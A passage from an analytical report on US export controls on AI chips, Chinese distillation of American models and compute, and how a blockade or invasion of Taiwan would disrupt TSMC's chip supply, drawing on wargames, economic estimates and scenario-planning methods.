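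If Chan is right, the controls caused some of the progress that has offset their effects. Supporters of the controls reply that efficiency doesn't replace compute. Anthropic points out that finding better methods takes many experiments, which need chips, and that a lab with more chips gains more from any given method. American labs can also copy what Chinese labs publish. This is a good argument that American labs will lead, but it is less convincing about the size of their lead, because Chinese labs can learn from American ones too.

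### Distillation

In distillation, a lab sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes little compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, training on 10 billion tokens of collected answers would take less than a thousandth of the operations in the original training run. The lab still has to do that original run, but it avoids much of the research, expert labour and trial and error that went into teaching the stronger model to reason and use tools.

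Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as standard, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

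The second view seems more likely. Distillation can readily explain how a follower stays close to the leaders, but it is a poor explanation for Kimi drawing level with most of them on the index Willison cites. Moonshot also launched its model only 52 days after Fable 5.1 was released. It could have collected answers from Fable 5.1 in that time, or used earlier American models, but it must already have had a strong model of its own.

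Access to chips doesn't guarantee a good model either. Amazon is one of the world's five largest owners of AI compute. Its Ergo was the best American open-weight model on 3 December, but Raschka places it 177 days behind the frontier and nearly three months behind Kimi.

### What benchmark scores leave out

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but argued that the United States would keep an important advantage in total compute. He noted that a model's score shows what one copy can do, but not how many copies a country can run. A company with ten times as many chips can serve more users, let each copy work longer on a hard problem and run more experiments.

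Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are losing ground commercially. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but low prices and weak demand for paid software in China could explain much of that difference. Releasing open weights also spares Chinese developers some of the cost of serving users, because other companies can run the models themselves. Bresnick notes that data centres full of American chips already do so.

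### Whether the controls helped China's chipmakers

Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips well before October 2022. It set up the Big Fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Anthropic cites both as evidence that the controls didn't start China's drive for self-reliance.

Critics are probably right that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by giving more companies a reason to buy from them. In 2021, a large Chinese internet company could order Nvidia's best products and had little reason to put up with Huawei's software. By 2025, Chinese designers were supplying about 41% of the AI chips sold in China, and the revenue helped pay for their next designs. Engineers who adapt models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips also find and fix faults that Huawei would not have discovered alone.

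The controls on chipmaking machines and memory, by contrast, have held Chinese chipmakers back. Without EUV machines and enough HBM, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, and its output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. An Institute for Progress figure in David Feith's testimony is lower, at 1–2% of all American AI chip production. Together, the controls have probably given Chinese designers more customers but fewer chips to sell. If Washington had restricted only finished chips, China's chip industry might have benefited overall.

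McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China partly because it feared Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire thinks Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and production plans don't support that fear. The H200's later history also doesn't suggest that sales would have slowed China's switch to domestic chips, because Beijing itself held the H200s back.

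### What the controls cost the United States

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, makes a wide-ranging case against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. He puts the cost to American and allied companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they could have spent on research. He also counts the mineral shortages among the harms.

The lost revenue has hurt Nvidia less than Triolo feared. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, almost all of it from outside China. Adamson, Khan and colleagues add in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that when factories can't meet demand, each chip sold to China is one that an American customer doesn't get. That argument would fail if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips to spare. It also doesn't apply to companies such as ASML, which can never recover sales to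 Chinese fabs that have switched to Chinese tools.

Jensen Huang mainly worries about a rival technology base. If Chinese developers write their software for Huawei's chips, and other countries then adopt Chinese models, those countries might buy Huawei's chips as well. American companies would lose customers, and Washington would lose the power to cut those countries off from chips. For now Huawei can't meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export. The worry will become more serious if Chinese production grows.

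Triolo also argues that the developers of China's leading models are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. But Anthropic says the Chinese military has obtained DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of drones, and a civilian developer can't prevent such use once its models' weights are public. Triolo's further claim that no military-linked organisation would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud looks doubtful. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed public tender documents and found at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, although it didn't show that they sent sensitive data.

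Triolo's most serious objection is about safety. In The Cairo Review, Triolo says the controls have blocked an international agreement on dangerous AI, because no agreement can work without China. They may also have made war more likely. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive advantage and depended on chips from Taiwan, it might take action there that it would not otherwise consider. Anthropic thinks talks have the best chance when the United States is well ahead. Rhodium Group describes a related argument, that Washington can risk slowing down its own AI companies only if China slows down too.

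Both sides are guessing about how Beijing would behave. A large US lead gives China a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to suspect that any agreement would keep it behind. The controls haven't prevented talks, since Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 while the main ones were in force. But those meetings produced no agreement on AI safety that would settle the question in Anthropic's favour.

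### Who gains from each argument

Nvidia has a financial interest in arguing against export controls because they limit who it can sell to. Its engineers know more than most outsiders about how good Huawei's chips are, but the company has reason to exaggerate their quality.

American AI companies, by contrast, have an interest in keeping the controls, which leave more chips for American buyers and weaken Chinese rivals, whose models are often much cheaper. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also gave up some business for its position in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But it competes directly with Moonshot and DeepSeek, and it is an important source for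 claims about distillation that outsiders can't easily check.

### Why timing matters

Much of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies think a few months of fully automated research could give the leader a decisive advantage, while Huang sees recursive self-improvement as another step in normal development.

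Compute would matter more if AI agents did the research. A lab's progress now depends on scarce human researchers as well as chips, but a lab with 12 times the compute could run 12 times as many agents. This is why Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could give the US a lead of 12–24 months by 2028, although Chinese labs have recently lagged by only a few months. The forecast depends heavily on research being automated by then, and on discoveries increasing in proportion to the number of agents.

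The value of the controls also depends on how fast China can replace what it can't buy. Combining the two uncertainties gives four cases. The figures are Rhodium Group's estimates of American compute as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use, assuming Washington strictly enforces its controls.

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI by about 2028 | The controls are most valuable. The lead is 12 times in 2027, and China has no time to catch up. | Nearly as valuable, because new Chinese factories would add little before 2028. |
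| Very capable AI in the 2030s | The controls still help. The lead grows to 17 times by 2030, and lost sales are the main cost. | The controls are least valuable. The lead falls to 5 times by 2030, and China needs fewer American chips each year. |

CSIS argues that the controls may work better over time because China can gather enough smuggled, weakened and domestically made chips while a leading model needs a few hundred thousand, but not once it needs millions. It warns that China could find another route, such as a new kind of chip or much more efficient algorithms.

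Huang would object that the columns aren't independent, since strict controls are what would make Chinese production grow fast. Rhodium Group also modelled a rental deal with Beijing, which allows a rough test. The American lead in 2030 is 5 times under the deal if Chinese production grows slowly, and also 5 times under strict controls if it grows fast. So even if Huang is entirely right about Chinese production, strict controls would leave the United States no worse off in compute in 2030 than the deal would, and further ahead in 2027. The disadvantage would come after 2030, when China had a large chip industry of its own and American companies had lost much of their leverage over China.

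The slow-growth column looks more likely before 2030 because China is short of memory chips. Experts disagree too much about when very capable AI will arrive for a policy to depend on one date. The controls make more sense to someone who thinks it could arrive soon, and the case against them gets stronger each year it doesn't.

### Why November 2026 won't settle it

No one can observe a China that had free access to Nvidia's chips after 2022. Researchers would therefore like Washington to change one policy at a time, but in November 2026 it restricted chip rentals and cracked down on smuggling while American labs were trying to stop distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes all three routes as closing at once and expects the American lead to grow from 3–6 months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the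 upper end. If the lead does grow that much, researchers won't be able to tell from its size alone how much of the increase came from chips and how much from the loss of American models' answers.

Differences among Chinese companies could help show whether chips or distillation matters more. Operators that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers need licences by 17 February 2027. If chips are the main constraint, companies that relied heavily on rented ones, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, should lose ground soon after that date to companies that own most of theirs. If distillation matters more, the labs that used it most should lose ground first, however many chips they have. This test would need reliable figures on how much each company rents and distils, which the companies have good reasons not to publish.

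## What a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would do to chip supply

A war over Taiwan could damage America's chip supply much more than export controls have damaged China's. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few TSMC sites on the island, and Beijing has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. If China cut the island off completely, the fabs would probably stop within about two months even if nobody attacked them, because they depend on imported fuel. If missiles hit the fabs, replacing them would take years. Chips already in data centres would keep working in either case.

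### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could begin with a quarantine, in which its coast guard stops and inspects ships bound for Taiwan while claiming to enforce Chinese law. In a blockade, its armed forces would keep ships and aircraft out. An invasion would probably combine a blockade with missile strikes and troop landings.

Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war under international law and a quarantine is not. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could call almost any operation a quarantine. Swift thought an alleged breach of Chinese law on making or exporting chips could be the trigger. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, expects a campaign of "routine" inspections, new customs rules and cyber intrusions, according to Fox News. The Chinese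 military practised disrupting commercial shipping in exercises in 2024 and 2025, Taipei Times (2026) reports.

Shipowners may not care much whether China's action is legally a blockade or a quarantine. In a scenario from *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), commercial traffic to Taiwan stops after the Chinese coast guard boards and seizes several ships. A milder quarantine that let ships through after inspection would delay chip shipments but not stop them.

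### How the fabs would stop

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to FDD's *Power Under Pressure* (2025). In all of CSIS's blockade wargames, natural gas ran out in about ten days. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks.

Taiwan's government could keep the fabs running after the gas ran out by cutting power to other users. Gas generates 30–40% of Taiwan's electricity, and TSMC used about 8% of the total in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Keeping the fabs running would be much harder once the coal was gone too. CSIS calculated that if nothing got through, electricity production would fall to 20% of normal in week nine, which is only enough for emergency services. TSMC's normal demand would be two-fifths of what remained. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game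 warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at this level.

Finished chips are much easier to move than fuel. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, so 100,000 of them weigh about 13 tonnes, a small load for a cargo aircraft. A quarantine that stopped only ships would therefore barely affect chip exports until Taiwan ran out of fuel. If China also closed the airspace, customers would be affected sooner. Bloomberg Economics, in a study republished by Insurance Journal (2026), expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks of such a blockade.

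The fabs also import photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers, mostly from Japan. It usually keeps for less than a year, so TSMC can't stockpile much of it. Spare parts come from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and the packaging plants need HBM from South Korea. TSMC doesn't publish how long its stocks would last. A missing part stops one machine at a time, so output would probably decline over weeks or months.

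Staff shortages could become a problem much earlier. ASML's machines might not run for even a day without someone managing them, according to Yadav and Reason's Bristol AI Safety Centre study of Taiwan's options. Engineers may not want to work under siege, and foreign governments would probably evacuate the specialists who service the equipment.

ASML can also switch off its EUV machines remotely, according to anonymous sources in a May 2024 Bloomberg story, which the Bangkok Post ran as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. But the command has to reach Taiwan, and McKinney (2024) notes in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that before invading, China could cut the 15 fibre-optic cables that connect the island to the internet. He considered Taiwan's satellite backup inadequate.

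Missiles could damage a fab even if China wanted to capture it intact, because many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial centres. The table gives rough timings. The fuel figures come from CSIS, the time to build a new fab comes from TSMC, and the rest are estimates.

| Cause | Where it applies | Time until production or deliveries stop | Recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
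| No gas or coal | Strict quarantine, blockade, invasion | About two months | Weeks to restart, months to ship new AI chips |
| No chemicals or parts | Blockade, invasion | Weeks to months | Similar |
| No flights out | Blockade, invasion | Deliveries stop at once | Fast, if finished chips are waiting |
| Staff stay away or leave | Mainly invasion | Days | Depends on who returns |
| Remote EUV shutdown | Invasion | Minutes, if the command arrives | Depends on ASML's help |
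| Bombs or missiles | Invasion | At once | Two to three years for a new fab, plus the wait for machines |

Even a fab that hasn't been attacked needs time to recover from a power cut. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power in a winter storm in February 2021 and took about six weeks to return to normal. Making an advanced wafer takes around three months, and the finished AI chip ships about ten weeks after that. So if TSMC's fabs shut down completely and took as long as Samsung's to recover, the first AI chips from new wafers would arrive about seven months after the power came back. Packaging plants could supply some chips earlier from wafers finished before the shutdown.

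Damaged lithography machines would delay recovery much longer. If TSMC lost 150 EUV machines (an assumed number), ASML would need about 21 months to replace them at its planned 2027 rate, even if every new machine went to TSMC.

### The blockade wargames

CSIS ran 26 games set in 2028, simulating 20 weeks of blockade. Each side had four levels of escalation. China's ranged from boarding merchant ships to attacking American forces. The other side's ranged from keeping Taiwan's forces close to home to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. The organisers fixed both sides' levels in 21 games and let the players choose in the other five. For each week, models estimated how many ships would reach Taiwan and how much electricity it could produce.

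In CSIS's wargames, Taiwan could defeat a coast guard operation alone, but it struggled against even a limited military one. When American forces stayed out, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for the island. When American forces joined, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, often with heavy losses. In one game, electricity production fell to 35% of normal before recovering by week 20. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft. Two of the five free-play games escalated to American missile strikes on China and Chinese strikes on Guam and Japan.

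The games measured electricity but not chip production. Even when the convoy defence succeeded, the blockade could have interrupted chip supply for most of a year, because the fabs might have shut down during the worst weeks and then had to restart. The games also assumed that China would blockade Taiwan and that Taiwan would resist, so they don't show how likely either is.

With no deliveries, electricity production in week eight was still at 80% of normal if Taiwan had built up its fuel stocks and made other preparations, but at 20% if it had moved further from coal and nuclear power towards renewables and gas. Storing more fuel would probably protect chip supply sooner than building another fab abroad.

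CSIS had earlier run an invasion game 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios, but Taiwan's economy was devastated, so a military victory would not necessarily save the fabs.

### What the world would lose

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics slightly raised its estimate of the first-year cost of a US-China war over Taiwan, to $10.6 trillion.

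| Change in output, first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |

The estimates combine a chip shortage, lost trade and a financial shock. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries using chips shrink in proportion to their chip supply, so a carmaker that gets 30% fewer chips makes 30% fewer cars. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, and output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%.

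The proportional assumption could be too pessimistic, because companies hold stocks of chips and can reserve scarce ones for their most valuable products. But the estimate leaves out the possibility that China cuts off mineral supplies, and it may understate the market crash that would follow if the AI boom lost its chip supply. If every factory that needs chips stopped, a war would cost more than 15% of world output. Both scenarios last a full year, although a blockade would probably end much sooner, according to the study. The study rates a full blockade as unlikely and a further rise in tensions as most likely, at a cost of 0.2% of world output.

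For AI chips, 62% is too low, because TSMC has about 90% of the capacity at 5 nm and below.

### What the Iran war tested

The war that the United States and Israel started with Iran at the end of February 2026 partly tested Taiwan's energy supply. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Asia rose about 70%. It also blocked about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers.

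In a tentative analysis in April, Epoch AI judged that higher power prices and tighter helium supplies were unlikely to interrupt AI chip production. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its fabs. Chipmakers could also outbid most other buyers for helium.

Later events fit this view. In July, Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reported that Taiwan's economy ministry had rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy. A week later, the Middle East conflict spread to the Red Sea, and Taiwan brought forward its winter fuel planning. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reported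 that domestic supply remained stable. TSMC's high profit margin in the third quarter suggests that energy costs did little harm to the company.

But the war tested only whether TSMC could afford expensive energy. In a blockade, TSMC couldn't buy gas at any price if no tanker operator would make the trip. Taiwan also never had to choose between powering its fabs and its homes, so nobody knows which it would choose.

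### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan hope that its chip industry makes war less likely, an idea known as the silicon shield. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2021 that other countries would not let a war happen because they all need Taiwan's chips (Taipei Times, 2021). McKinney traces the idea to an older argument that chips were to Taiwan what oil was to Kuwait, something the United States would fight to protect. By 2021 China depended on the chips too, which gave it a reason not to attack.

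American protection of Taiwan looks uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that President Trump froze a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan and called it a possible bargaining chip with Beijing. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries instead that the shield, American dependence on Taiwan's chips, will draw the United States into a war with nuclear-armed China. He says TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like a bribe for protection. The new fabs could also weaken the shield by the 2030s by making Americans less dependent on Taiwan.

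The shield deters China only if China expects an attack to leave it worse off. If it could capture working fabs, they would be a reason to attack. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, said in October 2022 that China might get hold of the "golden hen" but couldn't make it lay golden eggs. A captured fab would lose its ASML service and its Japanese chemicals, and probably many of its engineers. McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would find a good enough solution in time, as they did with DUV machines. Chen is probably right about the first few years. But an idle fab would also stop supplying the United States, and China might want that outcome for its own sake.

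McKinney also argues that export controls weaken the shield, because a country that already can't buy the best chips has less to lose. We can roughly estimate how much less from the Institute for Progress forecast cited earlier, which projected that China's available compute would grow by 4.2 million H100-equivalents between October 2026 and the end of 2027. If Chinese factories supplied about 1 million of these, China would lose the other 3.2 million in a TSMC stoppage. But if the November rule on rented chips works, China will lose about 1.8 million of those anyway, so a stoppage would remove only another 1.4 million.

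But AI chips are only part of what China gets from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to cut China's output by 8.9%, nearly three times the American loss, mainly because of the wider chip shortage. The harm to China's phone and car industries still gives Beijing a strong reason not to attack, even if its AI companies would lose less.

### Destroying or disabling the fabs

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole beneath a broken nest. To make the threat believable, McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic trigger and plans to evacuate the engineers. They also wanted Taiwan to publicise plans for missile strikes on Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai. They cited as a precedent Sweden's threat to wreck its own iron mines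 if Germany invaded during the Second World War.

Some Americans have talked about destroying Taiwan's fabs if China invades. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands", according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023). Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later chose as the Pentagon's head of policy, argued that the decision shouldn't be left to Taiwan.

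O'Brien compared this with Britain's attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir, in Algeria, on 3 July 1940. France had just surrendered, and Britain feared that Germany would take the ships. The attack killed more than 1,000 sailors who had been Britain's allies a few weeks earlier. Kumar begins an account of the chip contest with the same attack.

The comparison fits in one respect, because the United States would be destroying a friend's property to keep it from an enemy. But a captured warship needs only a crew, fuel and ammunition, while a captured fab needs constant foreign supplies. An owner may also destroy its own property without being attacked by a friend, as French crews did when they sank their ships after German troops reached the naval base at Toulon in November 1942. Britain wanted to keep the ships out of German hands, whereas McKinney and Harris wanted to prevent the invasion,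 which would require Beijing to know of the threat beforehand and believe it.

Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage, and that her argument implies buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. That reply is fair if Taiwan falls, but Taiwan held out in most of CSIS's invasion games, and in those cases it would have destroyed its most valuable industry unnecessarily.

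Taiwan's government has rejected the idea. In 2022 Chen denied that there were plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants, Taiwan News reported. In May 2023 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility. He was responding to the American congressman Seth Moulton, who had mentioned a threat to "blow up TSMC". Liberty Times Net reports that Moulton offered this as an example, not necessarily as the best strategy. McKinney says Chinese-linked sources spread the claim that Washington planned to blow up TSMC, almost always leaving out that this would happen only after an invasion.

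Yadav and Reason doubt that Beijing would believe such a threat, and think demolition could damage morale in Taiwan and weaken America's reasons for a counter-attack. They consider sabotage of key equipment more credible. Remote shutdown has the further advantage that ASML might be able to restart the machines if Taiwan survived. To guard against cut cables, each machine could be set to stop unless ASML regularly renewed its permission to run, but China could then shut down the fabs in peacetime by cutting the cables.

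### Whose compute would stop growing

A stoppage would reduce new compute most in the United States because American companies buy most of TSMC's AI chips. The table combines the estimates cited earlier from Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress. It assumes that 72% of all chips sold by the end of 2025, and 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, are in the United States.

| H100-equivalents | United States | China |
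|---|---|---|
| Available around the end of 2026 | About 31 million | About 4.6 million |
| Added in a year at Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output | About 17 million | About 0.9 million, plus foreign chips |
| Added in a year without Taiwan | Very little | At most about 0.9 million |

TSMC's Arizona site would add few finished AI chips until its packaging plants open. Huawei could keep making chips with dies from SMIC, though a war would cut off foreign parts and smuggled memory. China would also lose the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents it rents abroad, about equal to Huawei's annual output. The American lead would therefore stay at about seven times for the first year of a war. Rhodium Group expected strict controls to widen the lead to 12 times in 2027 if there were no war. A longer stoppage would help China more, because Huawei would keep adding chips while America's existing chips aged.

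Stratechery argues that this gives Beijing a dangerous incentive. If only the United States had AI that brought a decisive military advantage, China's best move would be to disable TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. Stratechery therefore favors letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and order their own from TSMC, so that China would have more to lose if TSMC stopped production, while banning sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs.

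China has a real incentive to destroy TSMC, but the chips already installed weaken it. If the decisive AI could run on those chips, an attack would come too late. Attacking earlier would make more sense if Beijing expected the next few years of chip production to be decisive, but it can't know that in advance. It would also have to accept a deep recession and the risk of nuclear war for an advantage that grows slowly. AI alone is therefore unlikely to make China start a war, though it could give Beijing a reason not to spare the fabs in a war that began for other reasons.

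A blockade would put pressure on Washington too. Cancian warns that other countries might urge Taiwan to submit, hoping that a quick settlement would restart trade. American AI companies would want a quick settlement for the same reason, since their existing data centres would keep running but new ones would have no chips.

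## How planners and novelists build scenarios, and how far to trust them

Planners have no real blockade of Taiwan to show them when its fabs would stop, so they have to imagine one. They do this in four main ways. A forecast gives the probability of a stated event by a stated date. A scenario is a reasoned account of one possible future, used to test plans. In a wargame, people play the opposing sides and their decisions shape what happens next. FICINT, short for fictional intelligence, is researched fiction written to inform defence and policy decisions.

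| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A precise question with a deadline, and the record of similar events | A probability | How likely something is and, over many questions, how good the forecaster is |
| Scenario | A decision, and experts' views of what could affect it | Several contrasting futures | Whether a plan would still work if the world changed |
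| Wargame | Teams with goals, an opening crisis and rules | A chain of moves and countermoves | How people with different interests might react to each other |
| FICINT | Research, characters and a plot | A story | What a danger would be like for the people caught in it |

The defenders won most of CSIS's invasion games under the rules used, but that win rate is not the probability that they would win a war.

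### How Shell built scenarios

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took up scenarios in the early 1970s because its planners doubted that forecasts would stay reliable through the changes they saw coming in the oil market. One of those planners, Pierre Wack, was a former magazine editor with an interest in Eastern philosophy (Harvard Business Review, 2013). In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so managers come to rely on their forecasts, which then fail just before a major change.

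The method that grew out of Shell's work usually goes like this:

1. Choose a decision and a date by which its results will matter.
2. List the forces that could affect it.
3. Separate what is already settled from what is uncertain. Wack's example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which is certain to reach the cities downstream within days. In the chip contest, a fab that nobody has started building by the end of 2026 will make few chips before 2029.
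4. Pick the two uncertain forces that matter most and give each two opposite outcomes. Combining them gives four futures.
5. Write an account of each future, including how the world got there.
6. Test possible actions in all four. A robust action makes sense in every future, while a contingent one helps in some and does harm in others.
7. Name early signs of each future, and put someone in charge of watching for them.

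A working group of the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society applied this method to chips in 2022. *Scenarios for Future US-China Competition* (Magistad, 2023) explains that more than two dozen experts came up with over 200 forces. A smaller team cut the list to 40 and then to two: whether the world economy splits into blocs, and whether the United States or China leads in technology. This produced four futures for 2032.

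| | Rival trading blocs | Open world economy |
|---|---|---|
| United States and partners lead | "Cold War 2.0": fear of war over Taiwan grows, and TSMC spreads its production to more countries | "Great-Power Happy Hour": America's partners feel comfortable selling to China, under coordinated export controls |
| China leads | "Downward Spiral": China has seized Taiwan, and TSMC's engineers have scattered | "The China Dream": Taiwan has joined China voluntarily, and TSMC works with Beijing |

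Choosing the two forces is the hardest step. The team ranked war as the most influential force but did not choose it as one of the two. Magistad lists 16 forces in rough order of influence. Tariffs, sanctions and export restrictions come 15th, although a narrower item about where toolmakers may sell their machines comes sixth. Export restrictions have since shaped the chip trade more than almost anything else on the list.

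The group counted an action as robust if it helped in some futures and did no harm in the others. Its robust actions included larger stocks of chips and a public agency to collect data on the supply chain. It also recommended blocking sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, but a ban would achieve little in the two futures where China leads, because China makes its own advanced chips in both. Jensen Huang would say the ban does harm by helping China take the lead. A four-part grid handles that objection badly because it ignores how the planner's own policy may help determine which future occurs.

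Companies and governments that take the last step seriously appoint a team to watch for early signs over several years. Magistad's group was temporary, so it left that job to its readers. One such sign would be Washington bringing back the affiliates rule on 10 January 2027, a step towards rival blocs.

Wack was unimpressed by simple grids. In 1970, Shell's French company combined two levels of natural gas supply with two possible French oil policies. The four resulting scenarios led only to strategies that Wack calls "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting". Shell's planners made more progress when they studied what each oil producer wanted. They calculated that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so Iran would have good reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. A price rise, which had been one of several possibilities, now looked nearly certain.

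Wack's article credits this work with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, but not with predicting when it would happen. In all four of the company's first global scenarios, oil-producing governments increased their oil revenues in 1975.

### A wargame about a chip shortage

*When the Chips Are Down* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an online game about chips that CNAS ran in April 2021. Thirty people from government, industry and civil society formed American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams. The organisers gave all three teams the same opening story but different goals.

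The story begins in January 2025, after a political crisis over American support for Taiwan. Three TSMC plants halt production for two months because the code they use to make leading-edge chips is corrupted, and the world runs short of advanced chips. The engineers can't tell whether the cause is a software fault or a cyberattack.

Each turn of the game covered a year:

1. Each team chose its diplomatic, economic, military or other actions, and named a target and an intended effect. The Chinese team could, for example, hack the air filters at a TSMC plant to stop it making 2 nm chips.
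2. The organisers used their rules to decide which actions succeeded. Teams that acted together had a better chance.
3. The organisers updated five measures: public sentiment, technology, the financial health of companies, chip output and chip demand. Changes in some of these, such as public sentiment, affected what a team could do next.
4. They added random events and told the teams what had happened.

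The game reached 2029 after four turns. Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* reports that the Taiwanese team tried to keep both the United States and China dependent on TSMC. The Chinese team relied heavily on economic tools, offering access to Chinese markets, recruiting foreign talent, restricting imports of Taiwanese farm goods and buying stakes in TSMC and ASML. The American team asked Taiwan to share technology and build leading-edge fabs abroad, but the talks failed and soured relations.

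The American team also wanted to bring Taiwan's chip engineers to the United States for safety. Taiwan resisted because it feared a brain drain, Barnes (2022) reports in *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China*. Becca Wasser, who helped design the game, told Barnes that whatever the American team tried alone "really fell flat".

CNAS (2022) drew four main findings:

- Taiwan wants to remain the dominant chipmaker because it sees its industry as a shield.
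- China is likely to use "grey-zone" tactics, meaning pressure short of war, to gain control of that industry.
- American and Taiwanese interests differ in ways that China can exploit.
- Neither the United States nor Taiwan can stop Chinese coercion alone.

The finding about differing interests is the most useful, because it came from the players' own choices. Later events partly support it, since Taiwan agreed in 2026 to large investments in American fabs but rejected the bigger move that Washington wanted. The finding about acting alone is weaker, because the organisers decided beforehand that joint actions would succeed more often.

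CNAS also ran the game only once and calls the result "merely indicative". CSIS could say more about a blockade because it played its game many times and could change one assumption, such as whether American forces joined in, to see what difference that made.

The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) criticises the CNAS report for putting chips at the centre of the dispute over Taiwan. China wanted the island long before TSMC existed. The article argues that Xi Jinping would almost certainly not accept Taiwan's permanent separation in exchange for a reliable supply of advanced chips. Bonny Lin of CSIS told Barnes that chips would not be among Beijing's top three reasons for using force. The article adds that CNAS never explained how grey-zone pressure would give China control of TSMC. China's economic punishment of Australia backfired, and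 years of pressure on Taiwan had not brought unification any closer.

One game that opens with a chip crisis can't settle that argument, because the players have to respond to the crisis they are given. Who plays matters too. When CNAS later ran a wargame for the House of Representatives' committee on China, all the members of Congress who took part played the American side, so they got good practice in making American decisions but none in seeing the crisis from Beijing's point of view.

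### The rules of FICINT

The best-known advocates of FICINT are August Cole, a former defence reporter, and P.W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America. They set out its rules in Cole and Singer's *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*:

- The story takes place in the real world. Characters behave as people in their jobs would, and plans go wrong.
- Every technology in it already exists or is in development.
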